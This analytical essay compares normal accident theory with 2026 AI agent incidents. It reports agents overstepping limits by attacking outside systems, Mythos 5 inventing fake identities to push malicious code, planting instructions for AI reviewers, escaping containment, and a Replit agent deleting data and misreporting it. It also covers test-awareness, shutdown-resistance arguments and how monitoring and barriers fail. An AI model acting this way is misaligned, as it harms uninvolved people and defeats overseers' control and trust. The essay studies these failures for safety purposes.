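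Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter to expect more false alerts and to trust the people in the system to catch them. Sagan was less confident, because the outcome might have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if the two countries had been in a crisis. He also thought officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes because they didn't want to admit that parts of the command system were badly designed. He found the record as a whole closer to Perrow's theory. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes a passage in which he says the problems came from "the inherent limits of organizational safety" and that the organisations were not incompetent.

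Leveson and colleagues reply that readers can take Sagan's near misses as proof either of luck or of how well the defences worked. The NORAD case supports both readings. A hidden link between testing and live warning caused the alarm, as Perrow would expect, but people then checked it against independent sensors and stopped in time. Sagan's point about a Soviet missile test matters because a real launch during the alarm would have made those sensors seem to confirm the false warning.

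Sagan's complaint that the military failed to learn is only partly fair. The 1979 and 1980 false alarms had different causes, and NORAD launched no fighters the second time. But the refusal to pay for a test computer is hard to square with an organisation that puts safety first, and it supports Sagan's argument better than the faulty chip does.

### Were these systems complex and tightly coupled?

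Leveson and her co-authors make a different criticism of high reliability research. They think the organisations were safe because their systems were not the kind Perrow considered dangerous. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors with limited, carefully controlled handovers, and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake. Rochlin and colleagues had also remarked in a note that controllers deliberately work well within their limits. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay its aircraft or send them elsewhere. Dulac and colleagues therefore conclude that these systems' good record "seems to support Perrow's arguments rather than contradict them".

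The sailor's authority to stop flights looks less remarkable because it covers only halting operations, which is nearly always safe on an aircraft carrier with little other traffic around it. It is harder to leave the decision to the person on the spot when stopping has its own dangers, as it did for pilots who abandoned landings at busy airports.

Their other argument is about how well people understand the technology they operate. La Porte and a colleague had written that high reliability organisations work with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". By Perrow's definition, people do not have such knowledge of an interactively complex system. Dulac and colleagues contrast these organisations with the Space Shuttle programme, which at any time had more than 3,000 waivers allowing the Shuttle to fly with unresolved problems in its most critical parts. Its engineers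 had known for two decades that foam fell off the fuel tank at launch but still did not fully understand why.

This argument is convincing about the machinery but less so about the people. Sailors understood cables and hooks very well, yet nobody knew how all the jobs on the ship fitted together, so the carriers were probably more complex than Leveson and colleagues allow. The argument about coupling is stronger. It does not explain the record of Diablo Canyon, which was tightly coupled like any nuclear plant, but one plant's record is weak evidence. A plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a system accident each year would have a 99 per cent chance of going ten years without one.

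The Berkeley group also chose organisations that could put safety first unusually easily. In a peacetime exercise, the main purpose is to get the aircraft up and down safely, whereas most companies have something to sell. NASA had a schedule to keep, and before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* it gave its shuttle staff screensavers that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline.

Dulac and colleagues suggest that combat weakens reliability, citing the grounding of the *Enterprise* and the case of the cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner. The *Enterprise* is a poor example, because Rochlin and colleagues say that it hit a rock off San Diego and link the accident to a demanding exercise. The grounding is in one way worse for high reliability theory than a combat accident would be, since it happened in peacetime to a ship that the team was studying. But the team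 had concentrated on flight operations, and navigation ran under more formal rules.

Leveson's point that a system can be unsafe even if all its parts work applies to crews too. A crew could follow every procedure and still have an accident if the procedures were wrong.

Leveson also disagrees with Perrow. In a mailing-list message, *USAF Nuclear Accidents prior to 1967*, she says the argument is that both theories are wrong because sociologists oversimplified the engineering.

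### What watching can show

Field studies are the best source on how people keep control from day to day. Accident reports and tables of releases would not have revealed how sailors listen to the radio, and the carrier with the shortened training showed what happens when a practice lapses. Control can also lapse much faster. APSF (2003), a patient safety newsletter, describes how the American submarine *Greeneville* struck a Japanese fishing boat after crew members whose jobs required them to question the captain failed to do so. According to the newsletter, the crew went from high to low reliability within hours.

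It is much harder to establish whether the practices cause the good records. The researchers picked organisations that already seemed reliable, as Roberts admits, and did not watch similar ones with bad records, which may hold just as many drills. Perrow complained of the opposite bias, that investigators only visit plants after accidents.

Roberts tells a story, probably untrue, about an army gun crew in which one man always stood aside with his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran explained that the man was holding the horses, which the army no longer used. A visiting researcher might have credited him with the crew's good record. *High reliability organizations* (2019) suggests that people could rate organisations on the practices thought to make them reliable before a serious failure occurs. Rating many organisations this way and then tracking which ones had accidents would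 be a much better test of whether those practices work.

Observation also cannot reveal the rate of very rare disasters. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, notes that none of the false alarms of the past 50 years led to a loss. But even if the chance of a disaster were 2 per cent a year, there would be a more than one-in-three chance of going 50 years without one.

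The carrier studies are a poor guide to technology that nobody yet understands. Sailors could hear that something was wrong because they knew what a normal landing sounded like. The Navy had built up that knowledge over decades while changing its ships slowly. When the researchers watched a new carrier leave the yard, its first crew could not arrange aircraft on the deck properly.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that in high-risk uses, people and AI together should form a high reliability organisation. The AI would watch for near misses and for odd behaviour by itself or the people, and could halt operations if the team became complacent. He would not allow AI where the people around it could not reach high reliability. About 91 per cent of the South Wales Police's face recognition alarms were false,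 for example, and trained staff at a public event can check such alarms, but an officer in a gunfight can't check one from a body camera.

That restriction is the most useful part of the proposal because people can apply it before they know how to achieve the rest. Dietterich also wants AI whose behaviour its human colleagues can predict, but the carrier studies contain no method for building it.

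## AI agents: incidents and tests

People who supervise AI agents have had far less time than an aircraft carrier's crew to learn what normal operation looks like. When an agent's first method fails, it may also switch to one that nobody expected.

An agent combines a language model with an ordinary program that carries out the model's choices. The program gives the model a goal, such as finding out why a website is slow. The model answers with an action, perhaps a command that lists the busiest processes. The program runs the command and adds the output to a record of the work so far. The model then reads the record and chooses again, sometimes hundreds of times, until it reports success or uses up its budget. If the record becomes too long for the model to process, the model writes a summary and continues from there.

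Amazon's management machines went through a similar cycle in October 2025, but they retried their leases in exactly the same way each time. So it is useful to ask whether a system in an incident changed its behaviour in a way that served its goal when something blocked it. A program that only retries doesn't change its behaviour, and one that crashes does so without getting any closer to its goal. A network router does adapt in a small way, because it sends traffic along another line when the first fails. But an engineer programmed that alternative beforehand, whereas an agent may find one that its developers never considered.

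### Agents that failed like any other part

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported on social media that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing for the time being. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not get the data back. The deletion brought the agent no closer to finishing its work, so it counts as an ordinary fault, like that of the Amazon program that put an outdated plan into effect. Replit responded by separating the databases that its agents work on from the live ones. Perrow would have approved of this remedy because it loosens the coupling.

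Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases that also began with an ordinary mistake. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, was testing how well they could attack computer systems. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and in all four cases it got into systems that belonged to outsiders. One outside partner had built all four tests, so the cases look like a common-mode failure. Scientific American reported a similar case at Meta, in which a testing error gave one of the company's models internet access and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company.

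If an agent's instructions say that everything it can reach is simulated, attacking a real company may be an understandable mistake, but the instructions don't explain everything. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts one of the four cases, in which a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python software. Anthropic found that the model's reasoning in these tests leaned towards treating its targets as simulated. The wrong network setting explains how the agents reached real systems, but not why the model's reasoning leaned that way.

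### Agents that found another way

A clearer case of an agent changing its approach happened outside any test. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him. Anthropic describes this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. If so, the agent switched from writing code to pressuring the person who had rejected it. The main doubt is what the agent's owner had told it to do, since an owner who encouraged it to fight back would deserve much of the blame.

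*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) lists three incident notices and nine misalignment reports that OpenAI had published by September 2026. In one of the incidents, agents found a way out of the closed environment that was supposed to contain them. This counts as rerouting because they got past a barrier meant to stop them. OpenAI's staff also did not notice for weeks that a group of models had done something other than answer the questions in a cybersecurity test, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database.

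Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an NBC News report of September 2026, in which Google said that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. A breach is serious in itself, but it doesn't show whether the agent was rerouting, that is, trying one way after another until something worked, or had entered a system that somebody left open.

Some behaviour would be harder to sort. Suppose an agent took a routine instruction as permission to weaken the monitoring of its own work. If it misread the instruction, this would be confusion, and a clearer instruction would have prevented it. If the monitoring was slowing the agent down and it looked for a reason to remove it, this would be rerouting, and a clearer instruction might only have led the agent to look for another reason. A false denial afterwards would fit rerouting better, although Lemkin's agent also made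 a false statement about its work, apparently without gaining anything by it.

### The British test of July 2026

The best-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Most details of the test come from the institute's *Incident Report*.

In July 2026 the institute ran seven models 122 times in simulated computer networks. Each model had to get into the network and find a protected piece of data, called the flag. The institute wanted to know the most that the models could do, so it left the internet connected to let them download tools and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

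On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. They found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, and listed 19 such actions over four days.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 cases, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models had no such cases in 44 runs.

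In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack*, meaning it tried to reach its target by corrupting software the target might use. It chose a project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The project's maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The sequence below combines the accounts of UK AISI and XenoSpectrum.

| What blocked the model | What it did next |
|---|---|
| The permitted ways into the network did not work | It searched GitHub for software that the network might use, and submitted malicious code to one project |
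| The code needed the maintainer's approval | It emailed the maintainer and invented other people to press for approval |
| An outside developer warned that the code was malicious | It posted messages from a fake account to make the code look safe |
| A reviewer pointed out the problems | It called them an "honest mistake", appeared to correct them and tried to add the malicious code again |

The maintainer never approved the code, and the run ended only when the model used up its budget. UK AISI found no real-world harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and Anthropic called its use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026).

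By the sorting question, this counts as rerouting four times in a row. Each refusal led to a different response, and each response was a sensible next step toward getting the code approved. On the ARPANET, by contrast, the three bad updates came back unchanged each time the engineers restarted a node.

The plan as a whole was much less sensible. The model had picked the project because its subject roughly matched the exercise, without properly checking that the test network used it. Even if the maintainer had accepted the code, it might not have helped the model get the flag. An agent can therefore keep getting round obstacles even when it is confused about its situation.

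In six of the eight other runs that Anthropic examined, the model had repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer running the test. In five, it had planted instructions for any AI system that might review its work. UK AISI was partly at fault for some of the behaviour, because its instructions for ten of the Mythos 5 runs mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. In seven of those ten, the model tried to attack the network anyway. A person in that position might also conclude that the instructions were wrong. But UK AISI says the faulty instructions do not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the model targeted outsiders even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

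### Replaying the attack with different information

During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the maintainer as a "persona", as if the institute had invented him or her for the exercise. If the model really was mistaken, the attack was mostly due to confusion, and better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this with replays.

They took the summary that the model was working from just before it submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 corrections, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet connection was real. They then either let the model continue, with another program making up the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer. They used nine levels of correction, from none to all 16, and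 ran the continuation 25 times at each level.

About four corrections were enough for the model to write, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 corrections. The researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, and the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The last result is partly encouraging, because one explicit order stopped 22 out of 25 attacks, while sixteen facts about the target stopped none. The order was only part of a summary, and the researchers point out that such limits would often come from the user or the developer, which might work better. Still, a stop order that fails about one time in eight is an unreliable means of operational control. With only 25 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. Somebody also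 has to notice the attack before giving the order.

The replays started after the model had already planned the attack, so they measure how hard an attack is to stop, not how often one starts. According to XenoSpectrum, recognising the harm early made attacks less likely, but attacks that had begun almost never stopped. The corroded boilers at Aberaman and the half-heated reactor at Moerdijk were also much easier to deal with early.

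Why would a model attack someone it has just described as a real person? Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning", by which they mean that the model reached whatever conclusion let it carry on with the task. Their main evidence is the arguments that Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. They identified 15 kinds that were clearly invalid, including these:

- The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so it must be bait for an attack. (Many real programmers use such assistants. This argument appeared in 90 per cent of the model's answers.)
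- The project's subject matched the exercise. (The model had searched for projects on that subject.)
- The date was 2026, so the environment must be artificial. (It was 2026.)
- A real exercise would never require an attack on an outsider, so this person couldn't be an outsider. (This assumes that the exercise required the attack.)

All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had merely been bad at weighing evidence, some of its errors should have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real. Lack of ability is also an unlikely explanation, because Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable models from the same company.

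This is good evidence of motivated reasoning, but it lacks one comparison. The maintainer was real, so a model that concluded "real" had plenty of valid arguments and little need for bad ones. A fairer test would add simulated people, in a task where the model could proceed only if they were real. If its errors then supported "real", the case for motivated reasoning would be much stronger.

People also explain away evidence. The operators at Moerdijk did so with their unsteady levels, but they did not change their explanation each time somebody corrected them. A model's written reasoning may also be an unreliable account of why it acts, and many of the attacking runs contained little reasoning. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of those runs included any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems.

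Mythos 5 was not the only model with a gap between its words and actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often kept attacking in situations where, if asked, they answered that the attack would hurt a real person. The size of the gap depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's.

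### How newer models behaved

The replays all came from a single incident, so the researchers also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios. Each gave a model a legitimate target and, as an obstacle, a summary of earlier attempts that had failed. The researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Maker | Runs | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
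|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
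| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column affects how to interpret the scores in the column before it. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it found no practical way to carry out the attack, so its score might be higher where attacking is easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the record of its work grew too long.

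Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with each more capable version. It also rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, then fell to almost zero in Anthropic's later models. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines a model's *alignment* as whether it reliably acts as intended, including staying within the limits people have given it. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may explain part of the fall.

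UK AISI is less sure, because the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. If a newer model holds back because it suspects such a test, its good score is weak evidence of how it would behave when it doesn't suspect one. After checking the replays manually, the researchers also thought that this suspicion partly explained Opus 5.5's good behaviour.

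The institute's caution seems right, but it isn't evidence that the training failed. Both explanations predict the same scores, and telling them apart would require scenarios realistic enough that the newer models rarely suspect a test. Researchers have also tested whether models accept being stopped, but those results are hard to interpret for the same reason. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier Anthropic model suspected a test especially often in shutdown scenarios.

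### Milder readings

A milder reading is that these agents were merely too persistent. UK AISI largely agrees, at least about its own incident, explaining that the model acted as it did to complete the task and that deception was a by-product. This is a good reason not to think of Mythos 5 as hostile or as having a secret aim. But knowing that the agent bore no ill will would not have helped the maintainer, and the case is still not an ordinary fault, because the sorting question is meant to identify systems that persist by changing methods.

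Another possible explanation is that the models thought none of it was real. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32 per cent may be a poor guide to how it would behave on the real internet. This explanation is weaker for Mythos 5, which made such statements in fewer than 10 per cent of the simulated runs and carried out its original attack on a real person. Models also sometimes state that they are in a simulation when they are doing real work. OpenAI found this in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic. At that rate, a million such sessions would include 7,600 cases.

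Safeguards were also missing. The programmer Simon Willison thought it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with an open internet connection and no filters attacked real targets. UK AISI acknowledges that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour, that it never told the models to leave outsiders alone, and that publicly available models run under different conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the models in the company's earlier incidents also ran without their usual safeguards.

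Willison is right that the results are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen in ordinary use, but they are a better guide to what the model does when nothing outside it blocks an attack. Filters can stop an agent from carrying out an attack, but they don't change which method it chooses. They are also safeguards in Perrow's sense, and people can switch them off or misconfigure them.

Published incidents may give a distorted picture in either direction, because companies choose what to disclose and may hold back the embarrassing incidents or publish only the most striking. The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly companies search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its tests and found three incidents, then found a fourth in a set of records that this search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records, many of them from other kinds of work,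 and found nothing else as serious. Four incidents in 481 million records is not a meaningful rate, because most of those records were probably from agents with no internet access.

Outside checks have limits too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assesses a different document from the same company. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Knowing this gives readers more reason to trust this review, but they cannot tell how many reviews a company has vetoed.

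UK AISI's figures are more useful because the institute reported all 122 runs, including the 112 in which nothing of the kind happened. It has also published reassuring results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed case of sabotage of safety research by the four models tested.

### Ordinary failures in the British test

Much of what went wrong in July 2026 would look familiar to an investigator of chemical plants. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. Shell had done much the same with a catalyst it last tested in 1977. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened, so the first warning came from general network security, up to three days after the behaviour began. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security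 Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with quite different causes, and that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored".

Better monitoring may not be enough if it relies on the model's own account of its actions. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitoring program would probably have missed the problem, because the model's reasoning described the attack as legitimate. The false light at Three Mile Island misled people in a similar way, because it too was only indirect evidence of what was happening.

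The summaries created a feedback loop. In the original run, the model had written words such as "persona" into its summary, so when it continued from that summary, it treated its own mistake as an established fact. Similarly, ARPANET nodes received the bad updates again from their neighbours. But the feedback loop can't be the whole explanation, because the attacks continued in the replays even though the researchers had removed those words.

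Human caution did most to limit the damage. A member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment, and reviewers refused to approve it. UK AISI admits that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on people being alert, with no technical barrier as a backup.

The strangest failure was a link between runs that the institute had meant to keep separate. One agent left public messages on GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. This is interactive complexity of the kind Perrow described, except that the link did not exist until an agent made it. On the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, the oil tank had been next to the pump room since the ship was built, and anyone with the plans could have seen that.

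## Does goal pursuit make a difference in kind?

An agent that links two tests that people meant to keep apart makes the system more complex while it is running. This could be a new kind of uncontrollability or a worse case of the old kind, depending on how "kind" is defined. A practical criterion is that two forms of uncontrollability differ in kind if remedies that work on one fail or backfire on the other.

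Perrow's own distinction passes this test. Inspectors were able to make boilers safer because a few known faults caused most explosions, but no inspector can look for a combination of failures that nobody has thought of.

If we apply the criterion carelessly, we will find differences in kind everywhere. Water puts out burning wood but spreads burning oil, as the crew of the *Dauntless Colocotronis* discovered, yet few people would say that the two fires are out of control in different ways. The remedy therefore has to fail because of the feature in question, here goal pursuit, and it should be one that people rely on in many systems.

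### The case for continuity

Several researchers have applied normal accident theory to AI with few changes. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argued that many AI applications may be even more prone to such accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Programs that learn from data are opaque even to their developers, and they can act too fast for a person to step in. Operators may also fail to learn from near misses, because nobody knows what a near miss looks like inside such a program. Maas also repeats Perrow's warning about safeguards, noting that an automatic tripwire is one more part that can fail without anyone noticing.

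He made an exception for slow decisions. A program that advises courts on prison sentences may be badly biased, but the court acts slowly enough for somebody to check the advice. His remedies were also roughly Perrow's. He recommended loosening the coupling, reducing the opacity, and limiting a system's speed and autonomy outside its intended setting. He also recommended varied designs, so that one fault doesn't bring down every system at once. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) also extends Perrow's framework to AI.

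In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database. They found some malicious intent in eight, but the AI itself could be called malicious in only two of those. One involved a computer opponent in a video game that exploited a bug to overpower human players, and the other involved Wikipedia bots that kept making competing edits. This was a reasonable picture in 2021, but it tells us little about agents developed since. They also wrote that an AI could do harm only through power that people had put directly in its control. That is hard to reconcile with Mythos 5's fake accounts, unless giving an AI internet access counts as giving it direct power over the people it can email.

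The best-known version of the continuity view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They want to control AI with methods engineers already use, such as fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and *least privilege*, the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They argue that careless systems fail early. If a robot told to get paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone gave it an important job.

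The events of 2026 only partly fit this argument. UK AISI caught Mythos 5 in a test, and Anthropic's later models performed much better, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But the test reached real people, so failing early was not harmless. An early test may also miss what an agent becomes able to do later. Daniel Alabi, an engineer quoted in Ramesh's *When the sandbox won't hold* (2026), criticised OpenAI for relying on one assessment at the start of a long task, when each new capability the agent gained called for another. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes a more basic assumption, that controls can be enough without alignment.

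Researchers in system safety, Leveson's field, are more impatient with claims of novelty. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws seven lessons for AI from decades of work on automated systems. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the idea that AI is "completely novel or alien". They trace most disasters to organisations' familiar habits of rushing, hiding bad news, pushing responsibility onto operators and mistaking safe components for a safe system. They would see such habits in UK AISI's decision to keep allowing internet access as models improved.

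They are right about the organisations. But their main AI examples are a health-care model that underestimated how ill Black patients were and a self-driving car that failed to recognise a person with a bicycle. Neither system tried to get around the people correcting it. These cases show that old methods suit much of AI, but they don't show whether those methods suit agents.

A different objection is that talk of agents "deciding" things hides the people responsible. AIhub published an argument that a machine that decides to delete a live system is only carrying out objectives and permissions that people chose, and Ahmed (2026) makes a related complaint about the phrase "going rogue". This seems correct about blame, but it doesn't settle which remedies work. The people who set an agent's permissions still need to know that if they block one route to its goal, it may try another.

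### The case for a break

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith contrasts nuclear contamination with an AI agent that wants to keep its power. Contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it isn't *trying* to spread, whereas the agent would be, and it might be better at spreading than people are at containing it. Carlsmith put the chance that such agents would permanently disempower humanity by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later raised it to more than 10 per cent. These are personal estimates, and the contrast does not depend on them.

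More importantly for engineers, Carlsmith also notes that aircraft and reactors may be dangerous, but they never try to look safer than they are. When an inspector pumps a boiler up to three times its working pressure, the inspector's presence doesn't affect whether it holds. An agent that could tell a test from real work, and had a reason to pass, might behave well only in the test. Engineers would then lose their main way of finding out whether any other remedy had worked.

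The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an agent could resist people without any ill will. Suppose somebody sends a robot to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch it if someone switches it off on the way, so a robot that plans well enough has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses Russell's reasoning to argue that self-preservation can be rational even for trivial tasks.

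Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will press the switch. Disabling it first raises the robot's chance of delivering the coffee from 90 to 100 per cent. But if staff would notice the tampering one time in five and take the robot away, disabling the switch lowers that chance to 80 per cent, and the robot does better to leave it alone. So a goal gives an agent a reason to resist, but people can often outweigh that reason. Carlsmith makes the same point with a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself. That need not cause trouble if his employer pays him, keeps him away from the company bank account and would probably catch him stealing. Preventing theft is harder if Bob is an excellent hacker. Russell's remedy is to build machines that are unsure what people want, so that a machine treats a hand reaching for the switch as evidence that it may be doing something wrong.

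*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls such systems "uniquely adversarial", and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that other technologies do not actively resist attempts to limit their effects. Burglars, spies and embezzlers also resist such attempts, so these systems are unique only among technologies.

Until recently, there was little evidence that AI agents resist being switched off. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong but found no convincing example outside toy environments. Agents have since got round real obstacles, but this falls short of the resistance Russell describes, because an agent can get round an obstacle without trying to prevent anybody from switching it off.

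### Are the failures consistent enough?

An agent that fails at random is closer to a faulty part than to an opponent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how random AI failures are. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that recurs on every attempt, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. A share of 0 means the model always fails the same way, and a share of 1 means its failures follow no pattern.

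The random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned or acted for longer, whether on science questions, programming tasks or safety questions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, and there was weaker evidence that they were more erratic on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

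This is good evidence for continuity, with two qualifications. The models date from 2025 and are older than the agents in the 2026 incidents. Consistency is also an imperfect sign of a goal. A thermometer that always reads five degrees low is consistent but has no goal, while a burglar who tries a different window every night looks erratic to anyone who records only which window he tries.

The British test suggests that an attack may start by chance, as an accident does, and that the model may then pursue it deliberately. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in only about a fifth of its runs, but in the replays it never gave up an attack until the researchers explicitly told it not to attack.

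### One fault against 10,000 routes

A search can greatly change the odds that a fault gets past a system's barriers. Suppose a system has six barriers, and each lets a fault through one time in ten. If the barriers fail independently, a chance fault gets past all six one time in a million (0.1⁶).

Now suppose an agent tries 10,000 different routes, and each has the same one-in-a-million chance. The probability that at least one works is

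1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

or about 1 per cent. The number of tries is realistic in scale. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the victim described "many thousands of individual actions", according to Scientific American. (One route may take many actions, so the number of routes was probably smaller.)

So far the agent has only made more attempts, and a system can do that without a goal. A server that handles 300 requests a second, for example, gives a rare fault 10,000 chances to occur in about 33 seconds.

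The calculation assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently. If they don't, the true risk may be higher or lower than calculated. For example, if one barrier stops every route, as when a machine has no connection to the outside, 10,000 tries are no more likely to succeed than one, and the true risk is far below 1 per cent.

But an agent may also learn from each failure. A combination lock with six dials of ten digits has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief can open it in at most 60 tries. An agent is in a similar position if it can see which barrier stopped it and keep its progress. With a one-in-ten chance at each of six barriers, it needs 60 tries on average and has about a 94 per cent chance of getting through all six within 100 tries.

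A chance fault can't do this, because it doesn't start from where the last one stopped. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment in which researchers searched for disturbances that would make a learning program fail. They found failures that random disturbances would almost never have revealed. Kroll and colleagues warn that multiplying small failure probabilities gives a false sense of control even in ordinary systems, and this applies even more to a system that searches.

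Monitoring changes the odds again. Suppose staff notice some share of the failed tries and stop everything the first time they notice one.

| | Nobody is watching | Staff notice 1 failed try in 1,000 | Staff notice 1 failed try in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent routes | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| One barrier at a time, keeping what it gains | nearly 100% | 95% | 2% |

Good monitoring therefore helps a great deal even against an agent that learns, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Poor monitoring barely reduces the risk from such an agent, although it cuts the risk from independent routes by nine-tenths. The table's right-hand column assumes that the agent does not learn which tries attract attention, and is too optimistic if it does.

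### Five remedies compared

The criterion is what happens when people apply the same remedy to a system accident and to an agent that keeps looking for another way to its goal. The table covers five remedies.

| Remedy | System accident | Goal-directed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | Works. The fault stays much the same while people work out what it is. | Works if it delays the agent's actions. Backfires if the agent keeps running while people think. |
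| Simpler design | Works. There are fewer hidden interactions. | Works less well. There are fewer routes, but the agent may make new connections. |
| Redundancy | Works if the parts fail independently. | Works against random errors. Works badly if the agent can find a weakness that all the barriers share. |
| Learning from accidents | Works if the same fault can recur. Does little about one-off combinations. | Closes the known route, and may move the agent to another or teach it to hide. |
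| Shutdown | Works if the system is safe when it stops. | Works if people notice in time and control the machines. Backfires if the agent prepares for it. |

Slack shows the difference most clearly. Rosen's colleagues could study memory copies for an hour because the ARPANET's three updates would still be there afterwards. An hour of study helps less if an agent spends it trying more routes. Slack also includes spare equipment, spare staff and general permissions that let people improvise in an emergency, but an agent can use spare permissions too. Making a payment or a piece of code wait a day for approval is a form of slack that helps with both problems, because people have time to notice a fault and an agent can't do much harm with the payment or code in the meantime. The maintainer on GitHub stopped Mythos 5's code by not approving it.

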